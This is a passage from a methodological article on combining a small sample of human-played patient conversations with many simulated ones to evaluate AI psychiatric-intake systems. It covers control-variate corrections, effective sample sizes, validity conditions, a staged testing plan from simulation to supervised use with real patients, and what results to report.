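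The system did 25 points better with the simulator than with people, but this doesn't inflate the corrected result. The formula adds one simulated mean and subtracts another, so an error that raises every case's score by the same amount cancels out. Errors that differ between cases cancel on average because the two simulated means have the same expected value, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains for simulated survey answers. The simulator only helps to show whether the 60 cases were easier or harder than the rest.

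### From control variates to prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call the simulated score a control variate, a quantity that varies with the one they want to measure and whose average they know. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) took the technique from a 1981 paper by Lavenberg and Welch and used it to combine people's preferences between two chatbots' answers with a language model's. This reduced the number of human judgements needed by up to 12.2%, or 24.8% after they trained the model on earlier human judgements.

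*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) tested this kind of correction on summaries and answers to questions, and cut the cost of human evaluation by 7% to 13%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for combining a few real measurements with many machine predictions. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added an adjustable weight so that poor predictions count for less.

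So far, the uses of this correction closest to simulated patients seem to involve simulated survey respondents and robots. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired each real robot trial with a simulated copy of the same scene. They needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for similar precision, but also found a case where the simulator was too unrealistic to help.

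### How many human conversations a simulator can save

Let Y be the human score on a case and S the simulated score. If the pool of simulated cases is very large, the simulated mean on the whole pool has almost no uncertainty, and the variance of the corrected score is:

variance = [Var(Y) − 2w × Cov(Y, S) + w² × Var(S)] / n

Cov(Y, S) is the covariance, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. The variance is smallest when w = Cov(Y, S) / Var(S). Putting that weight into the formula gives:

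variance = Var(Y) / n × (1 − ρ²)

The first part, Var(Y) / n, is the variance of the mean human score without the simulator, and ρ is the correlation between human and simulated scores across cases. The n human conversations therefore give the same precision with the simulator as n / (1 − ρ²) human conversations would without it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this number the effective sample size.

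The psychiatric intake study, in which psychiatrists played 60 cases with two systems, provides rough correlations for the formula. In the first pair of columns, an automated grader scored both kinds of conversation. The second pair compares the fully automated scores with the psychiatrists' grades.

| What the tester wants to estimate | Correlation, automated grader for both | 60 conversations are worth | Correlation with psychiatrists' grades | 60 conversations are worth |
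|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's score | 0.68 | 112 | 0.35 | 68 |
| Trained system's score | 0.43 | 74 | 0.21 | 63 |
| Difference between them | 0.14 | 61 | 0.09 | 60 |

A simulator may therefore help estimate one system's score but add almost nothing to a comparison of two systems. Based on the published figures, the trained system gained 0.21 with human-played patients, give or take about 0.04. The correction would narrow that margin by only about 1%. The human conversations are still essential because the simulated gain of 0.34 was far outside the margin.

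The values in the table are approximate because the study reports rank correlations, while the formula uses ordinary ones, and because 60 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the 0.68 correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.82, which would make the 60 conversations equivalent to between 80 and 183. For the difference between the two systems, even the top of the interval, 0.40, gives only 71. A tester could also weight the two systems' simulated scores separately, which might improve the comparison, but the published correlations don't show by how much.

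How much a simulator reduces the need for human conversations depends on how well its scores correlate with human scores across cases for the same system. Chaganty and colleagues found that an automatic measure ranked whole systems much as people did, but its correlation with human judgements of one system's answers was only 0.31. A simulator could likewise rank systems well but save very few human conversations. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) similarly found that language models imitating particular survey respondents could match average human effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

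The correlation between simulated and human results has to be about 0.71 to halve the number of human conversations needed. Physical simulators can achieve much higher correlations. In *Sim2Val* (2025), a driving simulator reached a correlation of 0.995 on one measure, and 138 real driving samples became as informative as 807. But reconstructing a recorded driving scene is easier than simulating a patient, who has to react to new questions.

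Noise in the human scores also limits the saving, because no simulator can predict whether a particular grader will be generous. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that even with a perfect automatic measure, they would still have needed about a third as many human judgements. Having two people grade each human conversation may therefore raise the correlation more than improving the simulator would.

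### Choosing the weight and the size of the pool

The formula assumes that the tester already knows the best weight, but the tester usually has to estimate it from the same 60 cases. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this extra uncertainty. It shows that, for normally distributed scores, the corrected estimate is more precise than the plain human mean only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.13 for 60 cases. Its formula reduces the 112 conversations in the table to 107, and the 61 to 60.

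Calculating the weight and the final score from the same cases can also make confidence intervals too narrow. In one of Mani and colleagues' experiments with 20 human-labelled cases, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labelled cases alone. They recommend splitting the cases in half, calculating the weight from one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This raises the required correlation to 0.19, so at 0.14 the 60 conversations would give only as much precision as 59 without the simulated results. The tester can avoid both problems by fixing the weight in advance from a separate pilot, because any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased.

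A weight of 1 is simpler but can make the estimate less precise. If human and simulated scores vary equally, this weight multiplies the estimate's variance by 2 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the scores, so the simulator helps only when ρ is above 0.5. At 0.14, the 60 conversations would give about the same precision as 35 without the simulator.

The pool of simulated cases also has to be much larger than the human sample. When the pool includes the human cases, the multiplier becomes 1 − (1 − n/N) × ρ². The psychiatric study had 127 simulated cases, so even at a correlation of 0.68, its 60 human-played cases would give about as much precision as 79 human-played cases alone. With 1,000 simulated cases, they would give about as much as 106.

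*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb for correcting automated graders. The squared correlation should be at least 0.4 for the correction to be worthwhile, and a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use. Arawjo's software also gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels. If the same limits apply to simulated patients, the base model's correlation of 0.68 would pass (its square is 0.46), but the trained system's 0.43 would not (its square is 0.18).

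### When the correction is valid

The tester has to pick the human cases at random from the same pool the simulator plays. If people play only the easy or interesting cases, the simulated mean for those cases no longer has the same expected value as the simulated mean for the pool, and the correction can add bias. The tester should remove cases that actors can't portray from the pool before sampling, and limit the conclusion to the cases that remain. Random sampling within groups, such as diagnoses or levels of difficulty, also works if the tester weights each group by its share of the pool.

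The choice of volunteers matters as well as the choice of cases. If the volunteers are younger or better educated than the intended users, the corrected score estimates how the system would perform with people like the volunteers. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a method for human raters who aren't a random sample of the target population, but the method can't make up for a group that is missing altogether.

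A correction calculated for one system can be wrong for another. In the psychiatric study, switching to simulated patients raised the trained system's score by 0.13 more than the base model's. A tester who applied the base model's correction to both would overrate the trained system by that much. A tester also can't rely on an audit to show that the simulator treats two systems alike, because the four existing audit suites that Zhou and colleagues at UCLA and Arena tested all missed favouritism.

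The tester also needs new human conversations when the simulator, its instructions or the population changes. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English widened with age, so a correction based on young adults may not work for older ones.

Changing the grader is another reason to check again. Arawjo describes an automated grader that had shown "substantial agreement" with people but still produced a highly significant false finding. If people both play the patients and grade the conversations in the human sample, the combined estimate corrects the errors of both the simulator and the automated grader. The drawback is that the correlations with the psychiatrists' grades are lower.

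### A plan in stages

A tester can use the simulated stages to reject bad systems and run human conversations only with those that might be good enough. The sample sizes below are starting points for a yes/no outcome, such as whether the diagnosis is correct.

| Stage | Size | Go on only if |
|---|---|---|
| Check the simulator | 160 transcripts, including planted faults, and two scripted questioners on 50 cases | The graders catch the faults, and focused questions clearly beat "Tell me more" |
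| Run the simulated test | Several hundred cases with and without questions, two simulators, and a separate set of dangerous cases | The questions help with both simulators, and clinicians find no dangerous pattern |
| Pilot with role-players | 20 random cases | The role-players can follow the cases, and the system shows no new kind of serious failure |
| Main study with role-players | About 100 new random cases, each played with both systems | The whole 95% interval is above the minimum the tester set in advance |
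| Supervised use with real patients | 100 patients, then 200 more, with a clinician watching every conversation | The system causes no serious harm, and clinicians rarely have to step in |
| Randomised trial | Depends on the outcome and the smallest benefit that matters | Patients do better, or equally well at lower cost |

The second stage can stop a system before anyone is at risk. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, the researchers wrote 256 simulated cases to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as by having patients hide a crisis behind a minor complaint. The trained system failed to send the patient for urgent care in 33 of these cases. A filter that blocks harmful text can't prevent such failures, because the harm comes from a question the system never asked. The researchers therefore want outside safeguards before any trial with patients, such as a checklist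 that keeps the interview open until the system has asked about safety.

The pilot is too small to show how much the simulator will save. With 20 cases, a correlation of 0.68 has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.86. The tester should therefore plan the main study as if the simulator saves nothing, and use the pilot to find unclear instructions, estimate how long each conversation takes and choose a weight.

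For a system that is right about half the time, 96 human cases give a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. With a large pool of simulated cases, the same margin would take 52 human cases if simulated and human results had a correlation of 0.68, and 78 if the correlation were 0.43. A comparison of two systems needs the full number of human cases. If the new system were right and the old one wrong in 20% of cases, and the reverse happened in 6%, a study that played 100 cases with both systems would detect this 14-point gain about four times in five.

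The tester should fix the number of cases before the main study starts. Checking for a significant difference halfway through and again at the end raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%, unless the tester uses a stricter threshold. The tester should still stop the study early if a serious safety problem appears.

Psychiatrists played the patients in the intake study partly to avoid exposing real patients to an untested system. The researchers name professional standardized patients as the next step, followed by real patients. If 100 conversations with real patients led to no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%. After 300 such conversations, it could still be as high as about 1%. A clinician should therefore monitor the conversations with real patients, as a physician did in the AMIE study.

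The combined estimate is hard to use with real patients because they don't come from the pool of written cases. To use it, the tester would have to turn each patient's file into a case record and simulate it, much as Badithela and colleagues copied real scenes into their simulator. But that record would include hindsight. At this stage it is safer to report the real outcomes on their own.

After an update to the tested system, the tester should rerun the simulated test and have people act out a new random sample of cases. Thirty cases would give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, enough to detect a large drop in performance but not a modest one.

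### What to report

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the corrected score and judge whether it applies to their own system and users. Besides the audit of the simulator, the report should include:

- how many cases were in the pool, how the tester drew the human sample, and how many human conversations were missing or incomplete
- who played the patients, how much training they had, and whether they knew which system they were talking to
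- the exact versions of the tested system and automated grader, with the dates of the runs
- any differences between the human and simulated conversations, such as the interface, turn limit or information the patient had
- the human-only, simulated-only and corrected scores next to each other, each with an interval
- the weight and how the tester chose it
- the correlation between human and simulated scores for each system and for the difference between systems, with intervals
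- who or what graded each set of conversations
- the planned sample size, the stopping rules and any departure from them
- every safety failure, including those in stages the system passed
- which later versions of the system, if any, the human results cover
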